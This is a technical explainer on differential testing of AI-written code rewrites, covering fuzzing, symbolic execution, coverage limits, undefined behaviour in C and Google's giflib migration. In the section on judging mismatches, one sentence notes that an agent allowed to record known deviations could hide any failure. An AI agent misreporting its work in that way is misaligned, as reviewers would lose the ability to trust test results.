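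Evidence for a constraint can come from the documentation, the checks at the start of the old code, or the code that calls it. A model can also propose constraints. Dristi and Dwyer had a model infer them for an earlier benchmark, then checked them by hand (*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, 2025). DIFUZZI replaces the hand check with three automatic ones: the generator must compile, it must turn 100 random byte strings into inputs without failing, and the old program must exit normally on each of those inputs. The model gets three attempts. In DIFUZZI's evaluation, only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made the old program fail.

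These checks catch constraints that are too loose, but not constraints that are too tight. They also steer the generator away from every input the old program rejects. If the old payment system rejects a payment with no currency code and the rewrite treats the amount as dollars, testing only accepted payments will miss the change. The tester should therefore run a separate batch of inputs that the old program is supposed to reject.

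The fee code also has a constraint that amounts must be zero or more. Suppose the company also sends refunds through this code as negative amounts. For −60 cents, the old formula gives −1000//1000 = −1, while `round(-60/40)` rounds −1.5 to the even number −2. The two versions agree on +60, so the constraint hides a second group of mismatches. Recording who set each constraint and why is worthwhile, because the results won't show that a constraint was wrong.

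### Recorded inputs and boundary values

With recorded inputs, nobody has to guess which inputs are valid, because real users or systems produced them. Later in a migration, the company can also copy live requests to the new program. However, a recording contains mostly common cases. Payments recorded in March, for example, would not test the year-end run. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express, 2026) describes test data for old systems as often limited to a few scenarios, leaving many unusual ones untested.

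How quickly a recording would expose the fee fault depends on the business. The two versions differ only on some multiples of 20 cents, so a shop whose payments all end in 99 cents would never record an amount that exposes the fault. Among whole-dollar amounts, the versions differ on $1, $5, $9 and every fourth dollar after that. A charity whose donors chose whole-dollar amounts evenly would see the fault in a quarter of its payments.

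*Boundary values* supply some of the inputs that a recording lacks. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, so the tester tries the smallest and largest allowed values and their neighbours. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* did this with fixed scripts and no language model. For whole-number arguments, the scripts tried the ends of the range, powers of two, the numbers one above and one below each power, and some values in between. They ran command-line programs with single flags and pairs of flags, on empty, binary, very large and missing files. These tests found faults that more elaborate checks had missed. Where the translation systems had recorded their own test inputs, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations appeared only on inputs those systems had never run.

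A standard list like this would probably miss the fee fault, because no power of two, or number one above or below it, is a multiple of 20. The useful boundaries are the amounts at which the calculated fee changes. The old fee rises by a cent at 20 cents and every 40 cents after that, so the tester should try each step and its neighbours (19, 20, 21, then 59, 60, 61). The programs disagree at 20 but agree at 59, 60 and 61, so testing only one step could miss the fault.

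### Random generation and fuzzing

Most programs reject random bytes at their first check, so the rest of the code never runs. A *grammar-based generator* avoids this by building inputs from the rules of the input format. McKeeman generated C programs this way and distinguished seven levels of input for a compiler, from random characters up to programs that follow the C standard, including when they run. Inputs at higher levels get further into the compiler before it rejects them. But a grammar-based generator can't produce anything its grammar leaves out, and an input that follows every rule of the format can still make no sense; for example, a payment request might name an account that doesn't exist.

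A *coverage-guided fuzzer* starts with a few inputs, changes them at random, and records which parts of the program each input executes. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. DIFUZZI combines this with its model-written generator. The fuzzer mutates the bytes, and the generator turns them into valid inputs. DIFUZZI counts coverage in both programs, which helps when the AI has added a special case that the old code lacks. By default, it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

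On benchmark problems, its inputs covered on average 96% of the old programs' branches in Python and 99% in Java. It flagged 92% of the pairs in which a separately written program behaved differently from the reference. Three language models that judged the same pairs by reading the code flagged between 51% and 82%. These were small, self-contained programs that returned a value or printed text, so the results may not hold for a function that also writes to a database.

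Coverage guidance can't help with the fee code, because the first amount tried executes all of it. No later amount adds coverage, so the fuzzer can find the fault only by luck.

### How often fuzzing finds what existing tests miss

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) measured how much fuzzing adds to an ordinary test suite. The study used 364 Python problems, each with a reference solution and some tests, from three benchmarks. Six models each rewrote every solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 refactorings. Removing those that timed out or failed to compile left 3,538 to analyse.

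Atheris, a fuzzer for Python, generated the inputs within the constraints from the authors' earlier benchmark. Each whole program ran on 1,000 inputs and each single function on 2,000. A refactoring counted as not equivalent if even one output differed.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Of those, passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 (21%) |
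| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 (22%) |

The share of refactorings that changed the program's behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The models did about as badly when asked to simplify the code as when asked to speed it up, although simplifying usually needs smaller edits.

These rates do not describe current models. Five of the six were already old by 2026 (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023), and the sixth, Olmo-3, was a recent but fairly small open model. The last column is more useful today because it measures the test suites as well as the models. Around 21% of the changed programs passed every test that came with the problem. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the changed programs. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests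 exercise the same paths.

The study probably undercounts changes in behaviour. It removed 830 refactorings before the analysis, including any that ran forever when the original finished. Testing on 1,000 inputs can also miss a rare fault.

### Calculating inputs from the code

*Symbolic execution* derives inputs from the conditions in the program. The engine treats each input as an unknown and follows the code. When it reaches a condition such as `amount > 10000`, it follows both branches and records what each requires. At the end of a path, a solver searches for values that meet all the recorded requirements. This can find an input that random search would almost never hit, such as one particular eight-digit account number.

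The method is hard to apply to larger programs because each branch can double the number of paths, a problem testers call *path explosion*. Thirty independent branches in a row give 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and loops add more. Some arithmetic, such as products of unknowns, is also hard for solvers.

*SEDCoT*, the July 2026 study of COBOL translation, compared this method with asking language models for test inputs. No open-source engine produced test inputs directly from COBOL, so the team translated each program into C with GnuCOBOL and ran the engine KLEE on the C code. With a limit of 20 minutes per program, KLEE produced inputs for 292 of the 319 programs, about 15 per program. These inputs covered 47% of branches, compared with about 52% for the language models' inputs.

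KLEE's inputs were nevertheless more useful for repairing the translations. Translations repaired with them gave the right output on 59% to 66% of a separate set of test inputs, depending on the model, compared with 49% to 55% for translations repaired with model-written inputs. The models tended to write ordinary inputs, whereas KLEE produced empty strings, control characters and extreme values.

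The separate set may have favoured KLEE, though, because it contained many odd inputs of the same sort. The team made 500 inputs for each program by taking one valid example and shuffling its characters, changing its spacing, cutting it short and inserting non-printing characters. These inputs executed 88.42% of the statements but only 52.97% of the branches. The two figures can differ because an `if` with no `else` has two branches but only one block of statements, so an input that meets the condition executes every statement and leaves the other branch untested.

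The paper calls this set of inputs comprehensive because every translation failed on at least one of them. But nearly half the branches were never taken, so that is doubtful. The programs were also solutions to programming puzzles, where the input is guaranteed to be well-formed, so some of the mismatches occurred on text that no user would have entered.

Symbolic execution works far better on both programs at once than on the reference alone. On the old fee code alone, it would find one path and produce one amount, perhaps zero, on which the two versions agree. With both programs, the tester can use the solver to find an amount on which the outputs differ, such as 20. CrossHair, a tool for Python, searches for differences this way. But the method needs an engine that can analyze both programs. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) rejects KLEE and a similar tool,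 CBMC, for proving equivalence because they cannot bridge the gap between COBOL and Java.

### Asking an AI to make the programs disagree

A language model can read both programs and suggest inputs on which they might differ. A model that can apply Python's rounding rule could suggest 20 cents after reading `round(x/40)`. It doesn't need to work out the right fee, because the old program supplies the expected output. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* similarly separates the choice of an input from the source of its expected output. A useless suggestion wastes only the time taken to run it.

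*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACToR, in which one agent translates a C program into Rust and a second looks for inputs on which the two versions disagree. The second agent reads both versions, tries inputs it chooses itself and writes a fuzzer suited to that program. In each round it submits three such inputs, and the translator has to fix the Rust version without breaking the earlier tests. ACToR runs ten rounds by default.

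The team compared ACToR with a version in which the second agent only looked for inputs that executed new lines of the C program. It used both systems to translate 57 Unix utilities, then tested each system's translations on the other's inputs. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the coverage-driven tests, while the coverage-driven translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's. ACToR cost about twice as much ($1,634 against $808), but the gap in pass rates remained in a smaller experiment with equal budgets.

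That comparison somewhat favors ACToR. Each of its inputs had made some version of its own translation fail, so they were harder than inputs chosen to reach a new line of code. Six programs with human-written tests give a fairer comparison. On those tests, ten rounds raised ACToR's pass rate from 89.2% to 98.2%, while a stronger model without the loop reached 94.7%. Removing the custom fuzzer lowered the pass rate on the other systems' tests only from 73% to 71%, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the agent to look for disagreements.

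In a large program, the agent may not find a way to reach the code that changed. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) addresses this for Python pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The tool traces function calls back from the changed code until it finds a function that users can call. It gives the model this call path and the change, and prompts it to write tests that behave differently before and after the change. It then marks the changed lines that no test has reached and prompts the model again.

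DiffTestGen found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. On the 439 from one dataset, it found differences in 350, while an earlier tool, Testora, found them in 277 even when it generated more than four times as many tests. Most of the improvement came from the calling routes, because adding only those to Testora raised its original result from 251 to 330. Most pull requests are supposed to change something, so the 78.2% is not a fault rate. Of 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen found a difference, a classifier flagged seven as possible regressions, and the authors confirmed five. In a rewrite that should preserve all behavior, every difference would need an explanation.

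Some differences appear only when the caller does something with the result. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Java library. The old method returned a new list, and the refactored one returned a fixed-size view of an existing array. The two contain the same items, so a comparison of the returned values passes. But a caller who tries to add an item to the fixed-size view gets an error. The SemaDiff tool has a model write code that uses the changed method as a client would, and then generates tests for that code. It classified about 76% of 183 commits correctly, and every change in behaviour it reported was real. It missed some changes, however, so a clean result from this kind of tool is weaker evidence than a reported difference.

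### Reaching code that no input seems to reach

Old business programs often contain code that runs only after a long series of events. A COBOL *paragraph*, a named block of code, might run only if the database returns a certain error after two particular files have ended. Ferenczi and colleagues tried six methods of searching for inputs on programs like this. Some covered every pair or triple of settings, others spread inputs as far apart as possible, and one learned during the run which values tended to reach new branches. All six stopped within two or three branches of each other. The team concluded that a better search would not help, because something other than the inputs was preventing the programs from reaching more branches.

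Their answer, the *Locksmith loop*, changes the programs:

1. Search for inputs until two rounds in a row reach no new branches.
2. Analyse the code to find a blocked paragraph and the condition that blocks it.
3. Have an AI agent propose a way past the condition, and make the same change to the COBOL program and the Java translation. The change might override a value that the database would have returned, or call the paragraph directly.
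4. Run both altered programs. Keep the change if it opens new branches and the two still behave alike, and undo it otherwise.
5. Search for inputs again from the newly opened code.

The largest program had 4,114 lines and 142 paragraphs. Input search reached 110 paragraphs, and the matching changes brought the total to 135. Final branch coverage was 91.90% (397 of 432 branches). By then, the agent had repaired the translation tool, and the Java matched the COBOL on all 166 test cases. The loop covered 96.8% and 74.0% of branches on two smaller public programs.

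A match in forced-open code shows that the two versions treat a situation alike, but not that the situation can arise. A mismatch there might concern a state the real program never enters. The method also needs a translation that follows the old program closely enough for every change to have a counterpart in the new one. The Java here had one method for each COBOL paragraph. A redesigned program, like the one in Mistral's migration, would have no obvious place for many of these changes.

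Three months later, the same group took a different approach on a program of 33,429 lines in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026). They ran COBOL paragraphs separately to find out what each one needed, then worked backwards through their callers to the start of the program. This gave them starting values and replies from outside systems that should lead to the target. They counted a branch only if a complete run from the start reached it and a repeat run behaved the same way. Requiring a complete run excludes states that no full run can reach. The method produced 849 test cases, which covered 78.1% of branches and 95.7% of paragraphs, and the final Java matched the COBOL on all of them.

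### When to stop: the limits of coverage

One test with a $10 payment executes every statement in both versions of the fee code, and both return 25 cents. Coverage is an attractive rule for deciding when to stop testing because it gives a number that rises towards 100%, but here it reaches 100% after that one test.

The October COBOL study shows the same problem on a large scale. After all 849 cases matched, the team planted 450 faults in the Java code, one at a time, and ran the cases again. The comparison caught 47.6% of them. In code that the cases executed, it caught every deleted file write and every deleted call to a paragraph, but none of the 35 rounding and precision faults. The inputs reached those lines with values, like $10 in the fee code, for which the rounding made no visible difference. The team examined 32 of the missed faults. Six changed nothing, and detecting the other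 26 required input values that no test case reaching the faulty line contained.

Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. If no input has taken a branch, the comparison gives no evidence about that branch, which is why one fault in the CReSS port went unnoticed at first. The tester can go through the unexecuted branches, try to reach each one, and record why any remain. After that, increasing coverage doesn't help, and the tester should focus on testing boundary values for each calculation and using an agent to look for inputs on which the two programs disagree.

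Coverage also rises quickly and then slows, so a plateau can make testing look finished when it isn't. In the October study, the first 50 cases covered 47.8% of the branches, and it took another 799 to reach 78.1%. The team stopped because it had passed its target of covering 95% of paragraphs, and it had not shown that the remaining code was unreachable.

### What a run without mismatches says about the error rate

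If the tester draws amounts at random, with every whole number of cents equally likely, each draw has a 79 in 80 chance of missing the fee fault. The draws are independent, so the chance that n of them all miss it is

(79/80)ⁿ.

That is 28% for 100 amounts and 2.3% for 300.

In practice the tester doesn't know the error rate and wants to work backwards from a clean run. Let p be the share of inputs on which the programs differ. The chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

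(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If n independent draws produce no mismatch, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, n draws would produce no mismatch less than 5% of the time.

| Amounts tried | Chance of missing the fee fault | Limit on the mismatch rate after a clean run |
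|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 3% |
| 240 | 4.9% | 1.25% |
| 300 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

The fee fault has a rate of 1/80, or 1.25%, so ruling out a fault that common takes about 240 clean draws. Rarer faults require many more draws. At a mismatch rate of 0.3%, a system that handles a million payments a day would get 3,000 of them wrong. To lower the limit on the mismatch rate to one payment in a million, the tester would need three million clean draws.

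The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a tester tries 300 evenly spread amounts and sees no mismatch, which has a 2.3% chance of happening. The limit is then 1%. The true error rate is 25% for the charity with whole-dollar donations and zero for the shop whose payments all end in 99 cents. These rates do not contradict the limit, because neither business receives evenly spread amounts. To estimate its own error rate, the charity would have to test a random sample of its own payments, and the result would hold as long as future payments resembled past ones.

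Fuzzed inputs don't meet this condition. A fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones, so they are not independent, and it favours inputs that reach new code, even if users rarely send anything like them. DIFUZZI also discards duplicates, although real customers often repeat the same requests. Finding no differences on 1,000 fuzzed inputs therefore does not mean that fewer than 0.3% of customers will see one. Boundary values and inputs that an agent wrote to cause trouble have the same limitation. They are better than random draws at finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate how often users will meet one.

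Statistical methods can help estimate the fuzzer's progress. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through a program as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will discover a new one. The standard Good-Turing estimate divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs. If 100,000 inputs have produced five such paths, the chance is about one in 20,000. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this to estimate the risk that an attacker will find a flaw the tester missed, assuming the attacker's fuzzer and resources are no better than the tester's.

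For a rewrite, this estimate has the same weakness as coverage, because it counts paths and the two programs can disagree on a path that has already been tested. The fee code has only one path. After two payments, the fuzzer has run that path twice and no path has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding anything new is zero, even if both payments were for $10.

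## Judging a mismatch: when the old program is not a reliable authority

For a payment of 100 cents, the old fee code returns 3 and the rewrite returns 2. A harness can detect that difference, but a person has to find out whether the AI made a mistake or the difference has another cause, and which fee the company should charge.

### Sorting mismatches by cause

One mistake can produce thousands of mismatches, so grouping them by cause before judging any of them saves time. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments in a day, the rewrite got 125 fees wrong, all because of the same call to `round`. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain likewise counted one defect for each faulty mechanism in the Rust source, however many inputs exposed it. Shrinking the input often reveals the mechanism. *SEDCoT* does this with *delta debugging*, which keeps removing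 parts of an input as long as the mismatch remains. If only one non-printing character is left, the fault is probably in the code that reads such characters.

For each cause, the tester can then go through these steps in order:

1. Run both programs on the input several more times, to see whether the difference is stable.
2. Find out whether the program has to handle that input at all.
3. Find out whether the language defines what the old program does with it.
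4. Look for a request or decision that explains the difference.
5. If nothing so far explains it, treat the candidate as faulty until there is evidence against the reference.

| Cause | What settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two runs of the old program differ in the same way | The tester |
| Input outside the contract | The documentation, and every caller that could send such an input | Whoever maintains those callers |
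| Behaviour the language leaves open | The language standard, sanitizers, and results that change with the compiler | The tester; the system's owner then chooses what the new program should do |
| Intended change | A written request older than the mismatch | Whoever made the request |
| Fault in the candidate | No evidence against the old result | The developer in charge of the rewrite |
| Fault in the reference | A contract, a standard or a memory error that contradicts the old result | The system's owner, with the security team if an attacker could use the fault |

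Step 2 causes many of the arguments. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes having an AI agent test the compression library zlib. The agent needed strict rules about what counted as a finding. Without them, such an agent reports calls that the library's documentation forbids and errors that the library is supposed to return for bad data. In a rewrite, a tester can dismiss mismatches that come from forbidden calls, but not those that come from bad data, because a decompressor is supposed to reject corrupt files.

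When nobody wrote the contract down, the best evidence of it is the code that calls the function. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system for translating C into Rust. The system gives the model examples of how the C program uses each function and treats those examples as contracts for the new version. A tester can read the same examples. The fee code's stated range is zero or more, and the two versions disagree on a refund of −60 cents. If the refund system calls the fee code with such amounts, they are within the contract in practice, even though the documentation excludes them.

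Rules for dismissing mismatches can be wrong too. Hassnain had an AI assistant do the first sorting, and added three exclusion rules after seeing the cases they would cover. One rule covered values that the C standard leaves unspecified, such as the sequence of numbers from `rand()`, and another covered negative numbers passed to certain formatting functions. An author then judged 12 of the cases without seeing the assistant's labels, and disagreed with it about whether two of them should count. One disagreement was over a precondition, and the other was over a real number-parsing defect that the rule on negative numbers had excluded. Twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a second person should check a sample of the mismatches a team has dismissed.

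For step 4, the request must predate the mismatch, because almost any mismatch can look like an improvement afterwards. ModernizeSpec's *Parity Testing*, a guide to software migration, describes a rule that blocks a code change that breaks a comparison test unless the developer updates the expected output and records a known deviation. A person should approve that record, because an agent with permission to write it could hide any failure.

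Step 5 presumes that a mismatch is the new program's fault, but the old program is sometimes wrong. In 12 of the defects that Hassnain counted, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C. Some of the 12 came from AdaTrans, which translates solutions to programming puzzles. For 7 of its 100 working translations, the original C program did not produce the answers listed for the puzzle. A study of whether translators preserve behaviour can reasonably count a correct answer as a defect, but a company with the same result would want to know that its old program was wrong.

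### Undefined behaviour in C

The C standard leaves many choices open. Some are *implementation-defined*, which means each compiler must make a choice and document it. For example, each compiler decides whether an ordinary `char` can hold negative numbers. Other behaviour is *undefined*, which means the standard places no requirement on the program. The program may crash, return a plausible number, or do different things in different builds.

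Suppose the company also has a C version of the fee code, with a check for payments that are too large:

```c
int fee(int x) {
    int n = 25*x + 500;
    if (x >= 0 && n < 0)
        return -1;            /* too large */
    return n / 1000;
}
```

On most machines an `int` can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. For a payment of $858,993.26, x is 85,899,326 and 25x + 500 is 2,147,483,650, which is three over the limit. The programmer expected n to wrap around to a negative number, −2,147,483,646, which the `if` would catch. But overflow of a signed integer is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume it never happens. If x is at least zero and nothing overflows, n is at least 500, so the condition can never be true and the compiler may delete the check.

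A build without optimisation will probably return −1. An optimised build may return −2,147,483, a fee of minus $21,474.83. The Python rewrite returns 2,147,483, which is the correct fee. The harness reports a mismatch with either build, but neither mismatch is evidence against the rewrite.

But that doesn't make the rewrite correct, because a version that charged nothing on this payment would be just as consistent with the C code. For such inputs, the tester can't rely on the old program and needs another source for the right answer, in this case the 2.5% rate in the company's contract.

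### Screening inputs for undefined behaviour

Hassnain used a three-part rule to decide when a difference between C and Rust could count. On the input in question, the C program had to:

1. run without a report from AddressSanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, when built with GCC and again when built with Clang;
2. give identical results at three optimisation levels, `-O0`, `-O1` and `-O2`;
3. give identical results with signed and unsigned `char`.

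If any of these runs failed or timed out, the input did not count.

Both sanitizers add checks to the program as the compiler builds it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for operations such as signed overflow and would report the addition in the C fee code. The study also enabled its check for floating-point numbers that do not fit in an integer when converted. The second part of the rule can reveal problems that the sanitizers miss, because a program with undefined behaviour often gives different results when the compiler rearranges it.

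The third part concerns an implementation-defined choice, whether `char` is signed. A byte with the value 233 is 233 in an unsigned `char` and −23 in a signed one. Compilers usually make `char` signed for Intel processors and unsigned for ARM processors on Linux, so a program that compares such a byte with 127 can behave differently on the two. The rule removed one difference in a text-decoding library for this reason. That was sensible for a study of published code, which might run anywhere. A company whose old system always ran on one kind of machine should instead build the reference with that machine's setting, because its users have only seen that behaviour.

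The rule misses some undefined behaviour, and the researchers had to exclude two apparent defects by hand. In one, the C program read stale data from the stack, the area of memory that functions use for their local variables. AddressSanitizer checks whether a program may access a piece of memory, but not whether the program has stored anything there. Varying the optimisation level reveals such a read only if the leftover bytes change and affect the result. Clang's MemorySanitizer and Valgrind check for reads of uninitialised memory, and a tester could add either to the rule.

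The other program passed text containing an out-of-range number to `atoi`, a library function that converts text to an integer. The C standard doesn't define the result, but `atoi` normally returns some number, often the same one in every build, so nothing looks wrong.

The rule can also exclude too much. One system's Rust translation of the Unix utility `uniq` crashed, but the study could not count the crash because the original C adds zero to a null pointer on every input. The C17 standard leaves that operation undefined, though it seldom causes trouble in practice. If the rule is applied strictly, the old `uniq` can never serve as a reference. That is acceptable in a study meant to count only definite defects. But somebody about to install the new `uniq` needs to know that it crashes, and could remove the null-pointer arithmetic from a copy of the C and rerun the comparison.

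Only 12 of the study's 180 candidate defects were due to undefined behaviour or broken preconditions. A developer who blames a mismatch on undefined behaviour should therefore be able to show the sanitizer report or the changed result.

### When the reference runs in a substitute environment

An old program's behaviour also depends on the compiler, its settings, the libraries and the machine. If the tester changes any of these, the reference may no longer behave like the system that people use.

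Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, gives an example from Runtime Verification, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. Klaus's team used language models to rewrite a Linux parser in Rust. The parser reads the descriptions that USB video devices send about themselves. The team copied the C code out of the kernel, compiled it separately and fuzzed both versions. One mismatch came from a calculation of the size of a video frame:

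bits per pixel × width × height / 8

The code uses 32-bit signed numbers, so the product can overflow. Signed overflow is normally undefined in C, but the Linux kernel uses a compiler option, `-fno-strict-overflow`, that makes the number wrap around. The team's harness had left the option out, and the mismatch disappeared when they rebuilt the C with the kernel's settings. The fuzzer eventually ran 54,019 inputs without finding a difference.

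The team then checked the value the programs agreed on and found that it was wrong. For a device that reports 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is 2³², which wraps to zero. The true frame size is 536,870,912 bytes. The error did not allow writes outside the allocated memory, but a size of zero could stop the video device from working. Comparing the programs could not have exposed the fault, because the Rust version had it too.

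Klaus's team reported the problem to the kernel's maintainers and proposed a patch. Somebody else had reported it ten days earlier with a better fix, so the team withdrew its own. While reviewing the other patch, the team found that the size could still be zero in one case, and a contributor to the driver asked them to submit a further series of patches.

COBOL programs raise the same problem on a larger scale, since few testers have a mainframe to experiment on. GnuCOBOL, the free compiler that supplied the reference outputs in *SEDCoT*, passes 9,700 of the 9,748 tests in a standard suite for COBOL 85, which is strong evidence that it follows that standard. But mainframe programs can also depend on behavior the standard does not define. In one example from the study, a program asks for two strings and prints "foo" if they are equal. With no input, it still prints "foo" because GnuCOBOL gives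 both variables the same starting value. COBOL 85 does not define the starting value of an uninitialized variable, so a mainframe compiler may do something else. The translation still had to reproduce GnuCOBOL's result.

Sort order can also change when a mainframe program runs under GnuCOBOL. IBM mainframes normally use a character code called EBCDIC, which places letters before digits, while ASCII, the code used on other computers, places digits first. A program that sorts account codes can put "A100" before "1A00" on the mainframe and after it under GnuCOBOL. If the AI's version runs on the same kind of computer as GnuCOBOL, the comparison will pass because both use the same order, even though that order differs from the mainframe's.

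The same thing could happen with the fee code. Suppose the company's original had been `round(x/40.0)`, written for Python 2, which rounded halves away from zero. On 100 cents it charged 3. The tester's machine no longer has Python 2, so the tester runs the original under Python 3, where it returns 2. The rewrite also returns 2, so the outputs match even though customers have been paying 3 for years.

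To guard against this, the tester needs some results from the real environment. Even a few hundred old invoices or reports will do, if their inputs survive. The tester runs the old program on those inputs in the substitute environment and compares the results with the stored ones. Any mismatch comes from the environment, because the program is the same. The sample should include sorted lists, empty fields, very large amounts and exact halves, where environments are most likely to differ. If nothing survives from the real system, a match between the rewrite and the old program shows only that they agree in the substitute environment.

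### Google's rewrite of giflib

giflib is a widely used C library for reading and writing GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*, from August 2026, explains how the company used AI to help rewrite it in Rust. The aim was to remove *memory-safety* faults, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. A picture from a stranger can exploit such a fault as soon as a program opens it. People had already fuzzed the library and found problems. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) reports two bugs, one of which let a remote attacker disrupt a program that used it.

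*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils asked Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the original names at the library's boundary so that existing C programs could call the new version. People had to correct some of the code, particularly where Rust exchanged pointers with C and it was unclear which side owned a piece of memory.

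The team then compared the two libraries and had Gemini repeatedly repair the Rust. They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and required the images to match bit for bit. They also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million iterations.

If the 30 million files were a random sample of those Google receives, and all of them matched in the end, the rule of three would put the mismatch rate for such files below one in ten million. That is an excellent result for ordinary users, but it gives much less assurance against an attacker, who would build a file that no ordinary user would send.

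The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C:

- The code that decompresses LZW, the compression method in GIF files, mishandled an edge case.
- An earlier patch had introduced a write outside the allocated memory.

Outside researchers later reported the second fault, which received the public identifier CVE-2026-26740. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-26740*, giflib overwrites an existing Graphic Control Extension, a small block of settings for one frame, without checking the block's allocated size. If the block is too short, giflib writes past its end. *CVE-2026-26740* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the publication to 18 March 2026 and rates the fault's severity 8.2 out of 10. 何 reports that Google had by then replaced the C library in its production systems and the fault did not affect them.

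The out-of-bounds write is undefined behaviour, so nothing the Rust code does on that input can count as an error. It is also a bug in the reference, because no user would want an image to overwrite unrelated memory. An input that fails the screening rule is therefore worth keeping as a possible bug report on the old program. Other people may be running the same code. Debian's tracker lists three Debian releases as vulnerable and a newer package as fixed.

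The LZW fault is harder to judge, because a decoder can mishandle unusual data and still produce an image. Someone may have files that display properly only because of the fault. Checking other programs doesn't necessarily show which image is right. FormatFuzzer's *How to make GIFs* (2021) generated a valid animated GIF that appeared as a large black rectangle in Safari, a small black rectangle in Firefox and white space in Chrome. A tester using any one of those browsers as the reference would have counted the other two as wrong. The format's specification is better evidence where it is clear, but where it isn't, the library's owner has to decide which files matter.

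The new library ran about as fast as the old one. Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which reduced the longest delays. Matching images could not justify removing the sandboxes, because a library can draw 30 million pictures correctly and still have a security hole. The justification has to come from the Rust compiler's checks, which are weakest at the boundary with C, where humans made most of their corrections. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

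### Whether to preserve old faults

Once everyone agrees that the old program is wrong, the team still has to decide whether the new one should reproduce the error. ModernizeSpec recommends reproducing it at first. In its example, which is similar to the fee code, an old system rounds tax to two decimal places when it should use four. ModernizeSpec advises the developers to note the fault in the test, copy it into the new program, and open a separate task to fix it after the migration.

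One reason is that users depend on what the program does. The GIFLIB project's page tells would-be contributors not to redesign the library because "applications beyond counting would break". AI agents have now rewritten the file-transfer tool curl in Rust, but in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, its maintainer, Stenberg (2026), attributes what curl has become to years of decisions and feedback from users. Some of those decisions may look like mistakes to people who weren't involved.

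Separate changes are also easier to check. If a system gets a new language and new tax rules at the same time, and its totals differ from the old system's, either change could explain each difference. If developers first make the rewrite match the old system exactly and then change the tax rules, any later difference must come from the tax change.

Other people started the rewrite to get rid of faults. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's creator on one such rewrite of a program for running JavaScript. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice or forgetting to release it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, and Rust releases most memory automatically. Reproducing these bugs would have made the project pointless. Klaus asks for evidence both that the new code behaves like the old code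 and that it no longer has the bugs the rewrite was supposed to remove.

A Rust translation can copy the faulty logic behind a memory fault, but safe Rust largely prevents the most dangerous consequence. Klaus's team deliberately put an old counting mistake back into both versions of the video parser. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its allocated memory, while the Rust version stopped with an error. The owner still has to choose what should happen instead, because an attacker can easily disrupt a server that stops whenever it receives a bad picture. Rejecting the picture and carrying on would be better.

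Other security faults do carry over to the new program. If an old login system accepts expired passwords, a faithful rewrite in any language will accept them too. Waiting until after the migration to fix the fault is a poor plan, because migrations often run late and the company would be knowingly deploying an insecure program. But if the company fixes the fault only in the new program, the comparison will report a mismatch for every expired password, and reviewers may miss a new fault among those mismatches.

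If developers can still edit the old program, fixing it first is usually better. They make the smallest possible repair, put it into production and use the repaired version as the reference. Users get the fix sooner, and the comparison can stay exact. This works for both ordinary and security faults, though a company may be retiring the old program because people are afraid to change it.

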